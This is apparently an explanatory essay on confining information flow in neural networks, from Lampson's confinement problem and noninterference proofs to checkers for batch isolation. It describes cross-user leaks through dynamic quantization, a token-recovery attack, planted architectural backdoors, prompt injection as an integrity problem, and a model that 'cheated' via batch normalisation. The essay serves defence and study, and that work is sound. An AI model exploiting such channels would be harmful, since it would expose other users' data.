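# Can the Architecture of a Neural Network Confine the Flow of Information Inside It?

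## What does it mean to confine information inside a neural network?

Confining information inside a neural network means ensuring that one part of the network passes on information about its input only through channels the designer has allowed. The term comes from computer security, where Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, applied it to programs that handle other people's data. In a neural network, confinement can depend on the architecture, meaning the way the network is wired, or on whatever the network happened to learn.

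### The network as a graph

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes the simplest kind of network, the feedforward network, as a layered graph. Each node takes the numbers coming from the previous layer, multiplies each of them by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function σ to the sum:

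y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The result y is the node's activation, which passes to the next layer. The network's computation graph shows the whole calculation, with operations as nodes and the values passed between them as edges. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines the architecture as the number of layers, the layer each node belongs to, and which nodes connect to which.

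Weights and activations change at different times. During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures the error, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model computes new activations for each input. Information can therefore reach an answer from the current input, through the activations, and from the training examples, through the weights.

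Most language models are transformers or contain large pieces of one. Text enters a transformer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a position. Much of the computation handles each position separately. Attention combines information across positions by computing, for each one, a weighted average of values from other positions, with weights that depend on the contents of the positions. Russinovich (2026) notes in *What the Model Cannot See* that attention is the only operation in a pure transformer that moves information between positions. Some newer models also contain recurrent components, which provide another route by passing a running state from each position to the next.

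Operators usually collect requests from several users into a batch, run the batch through the model in a single pass, and then separate the outputs. The requests share hardware and a computation graph, but none of them should affect the answer to another.

Designers have at least four reasons to want confinement. A company that processes its customers' requests in batches must keep them separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found over 200 models on the public repository Hugging Face that unintentionally fail to keep requests separate. A model that reads web pages or incoming mail should not follow instructions contained in them, but *GIF* (2026) describes how instructions, private context and retrieved data mix inside one continuous computation. A hospital or bank may want a model to reach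 decisions only through stated concepts that a person can check. A developer who trains on restricted material may want some users' answers not to depend on it.

### The confinement problem

Access control and encryption, the usual tools of computer security, govern who can obtain information. Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, points out that they do not control what a program does with data it legitimately holds. Smith's example is a tax program that needs the user's financial records to prepare a return and also sends billing information to its vendor. The user cannot easily tell whether the billing message also encodes the records.

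Lampson described the same situation in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants an assurance that it cannot pass the data to its owner. If the service does its job badly, the wrong outputs are evidence of that, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

The service could leak the data in many ways. It could keep the data until its owner next called it, write them to a file, or send a message. It could also encode them in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills limits this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. If the operating system refuses to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, the service can open and close a file in a pattern, and the owner's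 program can recover the pattern by repeatedly trying to open the same file and recording when the attempt fails. The service can also vary its load on the machine, which a program running at the same time can detect as a slowdown. That signal is faint and noisy, but a suitable code can carry a message through it reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

Lampson sorted the escape routes into three kinds:

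- Storage channels run through anything the operating system stores that the service can write and an unconfined program can read.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry information, and a dishonest service puts more into them than their purpose requires.
- Covert channels carry information although nobody intended them to carry any. The effect on the machine's load is one.

Later writers extended the word "covert" to storage channels as well. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, divides covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. A covert storage channel needs a location that one process writes, directly or indirectly, and another reads. UNIX, for instance, does not allow a directory to be deleted while it contains files. A process with low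 clearance can try to delete a directory and, if it fails, learn that a process with high clearance has put something there. Each attempt conveys one bit of information. In a covert timing channel, the sender varies how much of its turn on the processor it uses, and the receiver measures how long it has to wait. Shmatikov, in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes timing channels as sending information by when something happens instead of by what happens. Gligor grants that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally distinct in theory, and keeps the two names for consistency with the government's evaluation criteria.

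Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. This is enough to confine the program but, as he admitted, quite impractical. His more usable rule, masking, lets the customer determine everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer calculates the bill, and the service's owner can only accept or reject it. The operating system has to enforce the customer's choice for covert channels, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. If that takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on how much information the channel carries.

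Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program without having to understand it, and treated confinement as a constraint that the surrounding system places on the program while it runs. This approach transfers especially well to neural networks. The trained weights correspond to the arbitrary program, since nobody wrote them and nobody can fully read them, and the architecture corresponds to the surrounding system. A guarantee that comes from the architecture ought to hold for any weights, including weights that training has pushed towards getting information across.

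### Noninterference

A list of leaks may be incomplete, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines what must not happen. Group A of users does not interfere with group B if nothing A does affects what B can see. The test compares two runs of the machine from the same starting state, one with a sequence of commands from the users and one with A's commands deleted from that sequence. Every member of B must see the same output in both runs, for every possible sequence.

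A trained network receives its input all at once, so a simpler form of the definition will do. Chong traces it to a notion that Cohen published in 1976 under the name of strong dependency, and Wurm writes it out for networks. Divide the input x into a permitted part x_P and a restricted remainder, and let N(x) be the protected output. Noninterference then means:

for all x and x′: if x_P = x′_P, then N(x) = N(x′)

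In words, whenever two inputs agree on the permitted part, the protected outputs agree too, however much the inputs differ elsewhere. Here is a function with a two-line body that passes:

```
def f(permitted, restricted):
    scratch = restricted * 2
    return permitted + 1
```

And here is one that fails:

```
def g(permitted, restricted):
    if restricted % 2 == 0: return permitted
    return permitted + 1
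```

The function f computes with the restricted value, but changing that value never changes the result. When the permitted value is 5, g returns 5 if the restricted value is 4 and 6 if it is 7. One such pair is enough to show that g violates noninterference. g never copies the restricted value into its result. It only uses the value to determine which line runs, but the result still reveals whether the restricted value is odd. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copying a value or computing with it.

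The definition also shows why architecture deserves separate attention. Suppose training leaves a weight of exactly zero on an edge leading out of a restricted input. If there is no other route, the network satisfies noninterference, but one more training step may change the weight and let information through. Leaving the edge out of the architecture prevents this, because training cannot add a weight to an edge that does not exist.

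The definition compares runs with each other, so nobody can verify it by watching one run. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, classifies noninterference as a hyperproperty, which is a property of a whole set of runs. An operator who sees g return 6 cannot tell from that alone that a different secret would have produced 5.

Barthe also treats secrecy and integrity as two instances of one idea. Secrecy means that private data must not flow to public outputs, and integrity means that untrusted data must not flow to trusted outputs. Users who share a batch need both, since another user in the batch might read their data or alter their answers. When a prompt contains a hostile web page, integrity is the main concern. The page is the restricted input, and the protected output is what the model does next.

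Whether a program confines a secret partly depends on what counts as output. Smith describes a program that loops forever whenever a secret is nonzero. It satisfies Smith's definition, which compares only runs that finish, but anyone who can see that it has hung learns that the secret is nonzero. Another of Smith's programs seems to do equal work whatever the secret is, yet on one server it took twice as long when the secret was 0 because of how the processor cached the data. Security researchers call unintended observable effects like these side channels. (Researchers who build models around stated concepts use the same term for an extra path that they add on purpose.) The standard treatment, which Barthe describes, is to count the effect as part of the output, for instance by adding the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access. Küchler and colleagues exclude hardware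 and timing leaks from their analysis of batches, so their proofs cover the computation graph but not the machine that runs it.

The permitted part of the input must also be defined as carefully. Russinovich proves noninterference for a marked passage in a prompt, provided the passage's length and position stay fixed. The passage's length in tokens depends on its content, so the length can itself reveal something about that content.

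Randomness complicates this further, because language models usually draw each token from a probability distribution, and two runs on the same input may differ. Requiring only that the same outputs remain possible is too weak. Smith repeats an example of McLean's in which one thread of a program writes a secret number between 1 and 100 into a public variable, another thread writes a random number from the same range, and a coin flip determines which goes first. The final value can be any number in the range, whatever the secret is, but it is the secret with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200. The better requirement, probabilistic noninterference, is that the probabilities of the outputs do not change with the secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adapts this requirement to programs that call AI agents, but still allows a restricted input to influence whether the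 program terminates.

Wurm considers exact noninterference the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, a network that receives the secret will use it somewhat and fail the test, usually by a margin too small to matter. This objection is fair when testing a finished network that already has a path from the secret input to the output, but it is much weaker when the designer can still remove that path.

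### Four questions

Discussions of confinement often merge four questions, but answering one settles little about the others. In a lender's model, for example, one component might read an applicant's whole file, including a medical history that the lender is not allowed to use, and pass a single risk score to a separate component that approves or refuses the loan.

Noninterference is the precise condition that the medical history cannot affect the decision at all, and it either holds or does not.

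A channel's capacity is the largest number of bits it can carry per use. A 16-bit score can take 65,536 different values, which leaves room for a good deal of information besides risk. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, warns against treating a limit on bits as a limit on harm, because a sender able to choose what to transmit could use its only bit to reveal the most damaging fact in the file, such as whether the applicant has a particular diagnosis. The argument is theoretical and assumes that the sender and receiver can each work out which fact that would be. Without such a sender, there is no particular reason to expect the leaked bit to be the most damaging one.

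The lender reads the score as a risk of default. But training the two components together may have produced a score that tracks default fairly well and also varies with illness, just as the amount on Lampson's bill could be both a plausible price and a coded message. Counting the bits in the score would not show whether it also carries information about illness.

The lender may still be able to infer the illness from a long gap in employment or a run of pharmacy payments, both of which may be in the part of the file that everyone agrees the model can use. Goguen and Meseguer stated that their approach did not address the inference, "either logical or statistical", of unauthorised information from authorised information. A model could therefore satisfy their definition, with no path from the medical history to the decision, and still reject applicants who are ill.

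## How can a proof rule out a flow between two parts of a network?

Noninterference is a condition on every possible pair of runs, and there are too many to test, since even a single secret 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values. A proof has to start from the way the program is written and show that no two runs could break the condition. Computer scientists developed a method for doing this with ordinary programs between the 1970s and the 1990s, and it suits neural networks better than it suits most software.

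### Labels

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) proposed giving every variable a label and specifying which labels information may flow between, and in which direction. The smallest useful policy has two labels, low for public data and high for secret data, and allows flows from low to high but not from high to low. A richer policy could, for example, cover a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, where a label is any subset of those three categories and information may flow from one variable to another only if the second variable's label contains every category in the first's. Medical data can then flow into a variable labelled {medical, financial}, but nothing in that variable can flow into one labelled {medical}.

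When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lowest label that both values' labels may flow into. If the labels are subsets, this is their union, so a number computed from a medical record and a bank balance gets the label {medical, financial}. Denning writes this combination of labels as ⊕. Constants normally take the lowest label of all, because the number 99 in a program's text carries no information about any variable.

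Denning showed that any consistent policy of this kind forms a lattice, which is an ordered set in which every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Most of the assumptions behind this result only exclude absurd policies. For example, if a policy allows b := a and then c := b, it must also allow c := a, because a program could otherwise get around the ban by copying a through b. This property, transitivity, simplifies proofs because any sequence of individually secure operations is also secure, so a checker can examine operations one at a time.

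Explicit flows are easy to check. For c := a + b, the checker combines the labels of a and b with ⊕ and confirms that the result may flow into c. Implicit flows are harder because they can come from an instruction that never runs. In Denning's example, b starts nonzero and the program contains the line "if a = 0 then b := 0". Afterwards b is zero exactly when a was zero, so anyone who reads b learns whether a was zero, even when the program skips the assignment.

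Skipped instructions cause trouble for the obvious alternative to a proof, which is to attach labels to values and update them as the program runs. Denning gives a program of Fenton's, rewritten here in Python, in which a is secret:

```
b = False
c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

Suppose the machine raises a variable's label to high whenever it assigns to that variable inside a branch that depends on high data. If a is true, the first branch does not run, so c stays False and keeps its low label. The second branch then runs and depends only on low data, so b becomes True with a low label. If a is false, c becomes True and its label rises to high, so the second branch does not run and b stays False. In both cases b ends up equal to a, but its label is low.

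Fenton proved that checking at run time is enough if every variable keeps a fixed label. When labels change with the data, the machine must also account for assignments that did not happen, and those appear only in the program's text. One of Denning's remedies was to have the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, find every variable that a branch could change and insert instructions that raise that variable's label whether or not the branch runs.

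The other remedy was to check the whole program before running it. This does not slow the program down. It also prevents a leak that run-time checking can allow, in which a program deliberately attempts forbidden operations in a pattern that depends on the secret, and the program's owner reads the secret from the log of aborted attempts. Denning acknowledged that checking the program's text cannot find flows that the text does not specify, such as those that occur when a program reads past the end of an array, and that a hardware fault can make a certified program insecure.

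### Rules for assignments and branches

Denning argued informally that these checks were correct. Twenty years later Volpano, Smith and Irvine, in *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis*, restated them as a type system and proved that they work. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to a program's text, usually to catch mistakes like adding a number to a word. In this one the types are security labels. With only low and high labels, the main rules amount to the following:

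- An expression is high if it reads any high variable. A low expression may also count as high, since information can always move upwards.
- An assignment x := e is allowed only if the label of e may flow into the label of x.
- A branch on a high condition may assign only to high variables, on both sides. The same applies to the body of a loop with a high condition.

Volpano and colleagues write the rule for branches as

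```
e : τ      c : τ cmd      c′ : τ cmd
------------------------------------
   if e then c else c′  :  τ cmd
```

If the three statements above the line hold, the one below it does too. Here τ is a label, and "c : τ cmd" means that the command c assigns only to variables labelled τ or higher. The condition e and the two branches c and c′ must have the same τ, which prevents a secret condition from controlling a write to a public variable.

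These rules accept the function f from the previous section if its scratch variable is high, and they reject g because it breaks the rule for branches.

The soundness theorem applies to any program that the rules accept. If two runs of such a program start from memories that agree on every variable labelled τ or lower, and both runs finish, their final memories also agree on those variables. Since τ can be any level of the policy, this is noninterference for every level at once.

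The proof follows the two runs step by step, and with two labels it has four cases:

1. An assignment to a low variable can read only low variables. They hold the same values in both runs, so both runs write the same result.
2. An assignment to a high variable leaves the low variables alone.
3. At a branch with a low condition, both runs take the same side, and the argument continues inside it.
4. At a branch with a high condition, the runs may take different sides, but both sides write only to high variables, so the low ones still agree afterwards.

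The theorem covers only runs that finish, so a program can pass the check and still reveal a secret by hanging. The theorem as stated also does not hold for programs that use random numbers or declassification, a deliberate exception that lets a program relabel restricted data as harmless.

Soundness proofs before that of Volpano and colleagues imagined a machine that tags every value with a label, and showed that the checks agree with the tags. Volpano and colleagues objected that this did not show whether the tags themselves were right. They stated their own theorem only in terms of the values that variables hold. They could therefore accept some programs that look unsafe, such as one in which a secret condition sets the starting value of a temporary low variable, as long as the code using that variable writes only to high variables.

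### Why safe programs fail the check

Soundness works in one direction only. If the rules accept a program, the program is secure, but many secure programs break the rules. Let a be secret and y public, and consider the assignment

y := a × 0

Assigning a × 0 to y always sets y to 0, so y reveals nothing about a. The checker still rejects the assignment, because it combines the label of a with the label of the constant, and the result is high. The label of an expression depends only on which variables the expression reads, whatever the arithmetic does with them. For the same reason, the checker rejects a program that copies a secret into a public variable and then immediately overwrites it with 0.

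A compiler writer could add special rules for cases such as multiplying by zero or subtracting a number from itself, but the list would never be complete. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) showed why. A checker that rejected exactly the insecure programs would have to decide whether x affects y in the line "if f(x) halts then y := 0". To do that, it would have to determine whether f(x) ever finishes, which is Turing's halting problem, and no procedure can solve that for every program.

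Denning and Denning's checker therefore tests whether a program's text specifies a forbidden flow, rather than whether any run could cause one. It can always determine this, but it raises some false alarms. In their example, "if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z", the assignment can never run because x cannot be both zero and nonzero. The checker still rejects the program if the policy forbids flows from z to y.

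### From programs to networks

Most of these difficulties come from branches, loops and runs that may never finish, none of which occur in a feedforward network. It performs the same operations in the same order for every input and always finishes, so the exception for runs that do not end is unnecessary. A checker can treat ReLU as a single function whose output has the same label as its input, even though ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, as a branch might. Generating text does require a loop, but it is in the software around the network, which runs the network once for each new token until the network produces one that ends the text.

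To prove noninterference in a fixed graph, it is enough to show that no path leads from the secret input a to the output y. If the network runs on two inputs that differ only in a, every node with no path from a has the same value in both runs. Such a node reads only nodes that also have no path from a, because the connecting edge would otherwise extend that path to it. If those nodes have the same values in both runs, so does this one, because it applies the same function to them with the same weights. This holds for each such node in the order in which the network computes them, including y.

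The argument does not use the values of the weights, so it holds for any values. It does require the weights to be the same in both runs, so they cannot depend on the secret. It also requires every node to read only the inputs shown for it in the graph.

The argument also holds when the network uses random numbers, as long as the secret does not affect them. They can be treated as extra inputs, so the argument applies to each possible outcome of the random draws. The output's probabilities therefore do not depend on the secret either.

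Here is a small network with two inputs, a (secret) and b. The hidden node h1 reads only b, while h2 reads both inputs. The output y reads only h1, while z reads both hidden nodes. Two tables record the connections, with a 1 wherever the node on the left reads the node above:

```
First layer         Second layer

      a   b               h1  h2
h1    0   1         y     1   0
h2    1   1         z     1   1
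```

Multiplying the second table by the first, as matrices, gives the connections from inputs to outputs:

```
      a   b
y     0   1
z     1   2
```

The entry for y and a is (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0. Each entry counts the paths between two units, so the 0 means that no path leads from a to y, and y cannot depend on a whatever the weights are. In contrast, z has one path from a, through h2, and two from b, one through h1 and one through h2. A deeper network needs one matrix per layer, multiplied in the same way.

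The proof needs the 0s and 1s because they count paths, and counts are never negative, so they cannot cancel. If the trained weights were multiplied instead, two paths with products of 2 and −2 would add up to 0 even though both exist. That 0 would not even prove that the output ignores the input, since a ReLU on one of the paths could stop the two from cancelling.

The entry for z and a is 1, but z does not necessarily depend on a. If the trained weight from a to h2 is 0, a does not affect z through this path, and flagging the path is a false alarm, like rejecting a × 0. But the alarm is correct if the question is what the architecture guarantees for every possible set of weights. If the weights from a to h2 and from h2 to z are 1 and everything else is 0, z equals a whenever a is positive. The same construction works for any path in a network of ordinary ReLU layers in which each connection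 has its own weight. For such networks, the absence of a path is therefore an exact test of whether the architecture guarantees noninterference.

The test stops being exact when the graph contains fixed operations that happen to cancel a value. Softmax, for instance, turns scores into proportions by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If a network adds a to both of two scores u and v, the first proportion is

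eᵘ⁺ᵃ / (eᵘ⁺ᵃ + eᵛ⁺ᵃ) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eᵛ)

and a has dropped out despite having a path to the result. Attention masks also rely on a fixed value to cancel a connection, so they need a finer argument than counting paths.

False alarms are a nuisance, but a missing edge is much worse. Most networks contain normalisation steps, which keep activations in a steady range by subtracting the average of a group of them and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A designer who draws only the weighted connections could easily leave these steps out of the diagram. Suppose that the small network computes h1 = b and h2 = a + b, and normalises h1 and h2 together before the outputs read them. Let b = 3, so that h1 = 3:

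| a | h1 | h2 | Average | Standard deviation | Normalised h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −1 |

y still reads only h1, and h1 still reads only b, but changing a has flipped the number that y receives. Normalisation is a layer of its own, in which each result depends on both hidden nodes, and its connection table contains a 1 in every place. With this table between the other two, the product has a 1 where y and a meet. Normalising h1 only together with nodes that cannot read a would bring back the 0.

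### Checking real models

A large model has too many edges to draw by hand, but software can read them from the file that stores the model. Küchler and colleagues wrote such a program, the Batch Isolation Checker, to prove noninterference between users who share a batch. It reads files in ONNX, an open standard format that stores a model as a graph of standard operations, called operators, and the arrays of numbers that pass between them, called tensors.

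The checker gives every user in the batch a separate label. This is Denning's policy of subsets, with users in place of medical, financial and criminal records. For every tensor the checker also creates a shadow tensor of the same shape, and each of its elements holds the label of the corresponding number. It then works in three stages:

1. It fills in the labels of the inputs, giving each user's part of the batch that user's label. The weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
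2. It goes through the graph and computes the labels of each operator's outputs from the labels of its inputs.
3. It compares the labels of the model's outputs with the expected ones. This also catches a model that swaps two users' answers, in which every output has a single label but the wrong one.

Recording every user who might have influenced each number would be expensive. With 64 users in a batch, each element would need 64 separate marks, and a large model has an enormous number of elements. Küchler and colleagues noticed that the checker never needs the whole set. It only has to tell apart numbers that depend on no user, on one user and on more than one. They number the users and store just the smallest and largest number in each set. When an operator combines two values, the checker takes the smaller of the two minimums and the larger of the two maximums:

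(min₁, max₁) ⋆ (min₂, max₂) = (min(min₁, min₂), max(max₁, max₂))

The neutral label is (+∞, −∞), which changes nothing when combined with another label. A value that depends only on user 2 has the label (2, 2), and keeps it when multiplied by a weight. If an operator then adds something from user 5, the label becomes (2, 5). The two numbers differ, so at least two users have influenced the value. The label does not show whether users 3 and 4 have also influenced it, but two users are already too many. No later operator can make the two numbers equal again, because combining labels can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum.

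Each operator needs a rule for passing on labels, and the rule is usually much simpler than the operator's arithmetic:

| What the operator does | Examples | Labels of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Changes each number separately | ReLU, sine | The same as the input's |
| Combines two tensors element by element | Addition, logical "and" | The two labels at each place, combined |
| Computes one number from many | Matrix multiplication, convolution, maximum | The labels of all the numbers used, combined |
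| Rearranges numbers | Reshape, flatten | Moved in the same way as the numbers |
| Selects or overwrites numbers by position | Gather, scatter | A custom rule for each operator |

Matrix multiplication shows why ordinary layers pass. If each row of a tensor holds one user's activations, multiplying the tensor by a weight matrix combines the numbers in each row only with each other and with the weights, so each row of the result keeps its user's label. Taking a maximum over the whole tensor, however, combines all the rows and mixes their labels.

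Operators that select by position are the most like branches in an ordinary program. If one user's data determine which position the operator reads, the choice reveals something about those data, as an implicit flow does. If the position is a constant in the file, a rule can determine exactly which number the operator will select. If the position is random, the rule has to cover every possible value, so the checker stores one more mark with each label to distinguish random values from fixed ones.

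The proof depends on every rule being right. If the rule for one operator omitted something that the operator reads, the labels would still be consistent with each other, but they would be wrong. Volpano and colleagues pointed out this weakness in the older proofs based on tags. But neural networks use a limited set of standard operators, so there are far fewer rules to check than there are models.

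### What the checker found

Küchler and colleagues collected 1,680 model files, about a terabyte of data, from 519 repositories that the ONNX Community publishes on Hugging Face. The checker proved that 361 of the files keep users separate and flagged 269 that do not. It analysed even the largest models in under half an hour on an ordinary server without graphics processors.

The other 1,050 files got no verdict. Before running the analysis, Küchler and colleagues tested whether each file was a valid ONNX model, fixed any variable input sizes and worked out the size of every tensor, determined whether and how the model used batching, and confirmed that the checker had a rule for each of the model's operators. A file could drop out at any of these steps. Some of the reasons for dropping out have nothing to do with safety, so the 1,050 files are not evidence for or against leaks. But they show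 how far the method was from covering everything that people publish. The checker flagged 43% of the 630 files that got a verdict.

All the leaks came from one operator, DynamicQuantizeLinear. Quantization speeds up a model by replacing precise numbers with coarse ones, typically whole numbers from 0 to 255, which fit in eight bits. This requires a scale, the size of the step between one whole number and the next. An engineer can set the scale in advance, which is called static quantization. In dynamic quantization, the model computes it from the activations of the current input, which usually gives better accuracy.

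Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Quantamination*, give the formulas. For a tensor X that contains the activations of the whole batch, the scale α and the zero point β are

α = (max(X) − min(X)) / 255

β = −round(min(X) / α)

and each activation x becomes the whole number round(x/α + β), limited to the range from 0 to 255. The model recovers an approximate value by subtracting β and multiplying by α. The maximum and minimum run over all the users in the batch, so every user's activations can affect the scale, and the scale affects how the model rounds everyone's numbers.

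Suppose user 1's activations are 0, 1.234 and 2, and user 2's activations are positive. The smallest value in the batch is then 0, which makes β = 0. The table shows what happens to user 1's middle activation for two different inputs from user 2, and what would happen if the scale came from user 1's activations alone:

| Scale computed from | Largest activation | α | 1.234 becomes | Recovered value |
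|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both users, user 2's largest is 2.55 | 2.55 | 0.01 | 123 | 1.23 |
| Both users, user 2's largest is 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 1.20 |
| User 1 only | 2 | 0.0078 | 157 | 1.231 |

User 1 sent the same input both times, but the model continues with 1.23 in one case and 1.20 in the other. In this example, user 2 has an effect only by exceeding user 1's largest activation, because values between the minimum and maximum don't affect the scale. This still violates noninterference, which allows no exceptions. A model may also quantize its activations at many layers, with a new minimum and maximum at each one.

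A flag from the checker is weaker evidence than a proof, because later rounding might remove the difference before it reaches the output. Küchler and colleagues did not test whether anyone could exploit the 269 models and thought it might be difficult. Foerster and colleagues then showed that this kind of leak can be severe even when the differences are small. An observer who shared a batch with one other user recovered between 99.6% and 100% of that user's tokens from small changes in the log probability of the observer's own top token. The batches held only two requests, and the observer knew which model was running. Larger batches can add noise, and variations in hardware and software make the attack harder on a real service.

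Computing a separate scale for each token fixes the leak, because one user's maximum or minimum no longer affects another user's scale. This removes the edges that joined the users in the graph, so the proof holds for any weights. A static scale also works, since it is a constant like the weights. Foerster and colleagues report that separate scales per token are already standard for 8-bit whole numbers in software that serves language models, because they are more accurate and can be faster. In April 2026, shared scales were still the default in several places, including one mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and the general-purpose tools ONNX Runtime and PyTorch.

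All of these leaks were accidental, as are those from some routers in mixtures of experts. But someone who can edit a model file before an operator deploys it can plant a flow between users deliberately. Küchler and colleagues demonstrated this and designed the checker to catch those flows too.

### What the proof leaves out

Each of the 361 proofs applies to one set of input sizes. A model that keeps users separate in a batch of eight could in principle mix them in a batch of sixteen, so Küchler and colleagues advise anyone deploying a model to check every size they use. The checker cannot handle models in which the size of a tensor depends on a user's data, or models whose operations are determined only while they run. It also needs new rules whenever developers introduce new operators.

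The proof treats the sizes of inputs and outputs as public and assumes that a user's place in the batch reveals nothing. It also assumes that the serving software, which assembles the batches and stores data between steps, keeps users' data separate, but this can fail. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, recall that a caching bug in 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats. The bug was outside the model, so no analysis of the model could have found it.

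Küchler and colleagues also assume that the compiler, which turns the graph into instructions for a particular machine and often rearranges it to run faster, preserves the flows they checked. But compilers contain mistakes. *DiTOX* (2025) examines the ONNX Optimizer, a widely used tool that rewrites ONNX graphs, and notes that nobody had systematically evaluated whether it preserves the behaviour of the models it changes. *DiTOX* runs 130 models on the same inputs before and after rewriting and compares the results. Tests like these can find wrong answers, but they are less suited to finding a new path between users, because a rewritten model could pass every test and still let one user's input affect another user's output on inputs that nobody tried. Running the checker again on the rewritten graph would address this, at least for tools whose output is another ONNX file.

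GIFT, a system built by Shi and colleagues, works at a lower level, tracking each user's data through kernels, the programs that run on the graphics processor (GPU). Monitoring every instruction would be far too slow, and they cite a threefold slowdown for earlier methods. But the kernels used to serve language models are known in advance and contain few branches, so GIFT can analyse each one beforehand and derive a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs. While the model runs, a small trusted program called the monitor applies these rules on the main processor without altering the kernels. This is a compromise between Denning's two approaches, because the labels change at run time but the rules for changing them come from the kernel's code and so cover flows that a particular run might not show.

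The monitor requires every byte of private data to have exactly one owner, so a quantization scale computed from several users' activations would break this rule. The serving software, which for vLLM is about 146,000 lines of code and changes constantly, receives private data only in encrypted form. Each user's data has a different key, and only the monitor can decrypt it. An operator therefore has to trust the monitor's 5,600 lines instead of the whole serving program.

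Shi and colleagues also showed why checking the model's graph is not enough. Two users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting to a vLLM server whose serving software had been compromised, and both got a reply addressed to Alice. The kernels were unmodified and harmless, but the compromised software had pointed them at the wrong user's data. GIFT guards against this by tracking who owns the memory that each kernel reads. It reduces throughput by 4% to 10.7%, depending on the setup. Neither GIFT nor the Batch Isolation Checker covers timing or other side channels. GIFT also does not guarantee correct answers, because Shi and colleagues assume that people will notice badly wrong ones.

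## Which channels do designers overlook, and does training find them?

A proof of noninterference covers only the values that its author thought to include, and covert channels tend to run through the others. Gligor, following the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer, notes that these channels use variables "not normally viewed as data objects". The number of free blocks on a disk is one such variable. One program can send a signal by filling the disk, and another can receive it by checking whether any room is left.

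### Listing what is shared

In 1983 Kemmerer proposed a systematic way to look for these variables, the shared resource matrix. As Gligor describes it, the analyst goes through five steps:

1. List every operation that a program can ask the system to perform.
2. Draw a table with the operations as rows and the attributes of shared resources as columns. Write R where an operation reads an attribute and M where it modifies one.
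3. Add the indirect reads. If an operation reads x, and another operation sets x according to y, the first operation can also read y.
4. Examine each column that contains both an R and an M. The system may already permit the flow, the flow may carry nothing useful, or the sender and receiver may be the same program. Anything else is a potential covert channel.
5. For each potential channel, look for a sequence of steps that would actually send information through it.

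The method does not require anyone to label the variables first, so it can start from an informal description of the system. But its results depend on how complete that description is. Gligor compares an analysis of Secure Xenix, a version of UNIX, based on its manuals with an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Published diagrams of neural networks have the same weakness, since they often leave out padding, normalisation and rounding.

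The table below applies the idea to a transformer, and to the convolutional layers that many image models use:

| Shared resource | What can alter it | What can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics, such as an activation's average over the batch | Every example in the batch | Every example that the network normalises with them |
| Places in an expert | Tokens that take a place | Tokens that compete for the same expert |
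| The border of an image | Moving the picture relative to the border | Pixels near the border and, after more layers, pixels further in |
| Position in a sequence | Adding or removing earlier tokens | Every later token |
| Low-order digits of activations | The layer or network that writes the value | The layer or network that reads it |

Gligor distinguishes potential channels from real ones, for which someone can find a working sequence of steps. In a neural network, training may find that sequence without anyone intending it. This suggests two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights, leads the network to use a channel when doing so lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The second is that an open channel may stay unused when using it does not lower the loss.

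### Batch statistics

He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained image networks by contrastive learning, which needs no human labels. They made two randomly altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it differently. One network turned the first version into a list of 128 numbers, the query, and a second network turned the other version into a list of the same length, the key. The loss is low when a query is more similar to its own key than to the keys of other photographs:

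loss = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/τ) ]

Here q is the query, k₊ is the key from the same photograph, and the sum runs over k₊ and the keys of other photographs. The product q·k is larger when the two lists are more similar, and τ is a constant. The network is meant to get a low loss by representing what the photograph shows, because cropping leaves the contents mostly the same.

Both networks used batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each activation using its mean and standard deviation over the batch. He and colleagues split each batch of 256 photographs among eight GPUs, and each GPU normalised its own share. The loss fell easily, but the representations were poor. They wrote that the model appeared to "cheat", possibly because normalisation leaked information between photographs.

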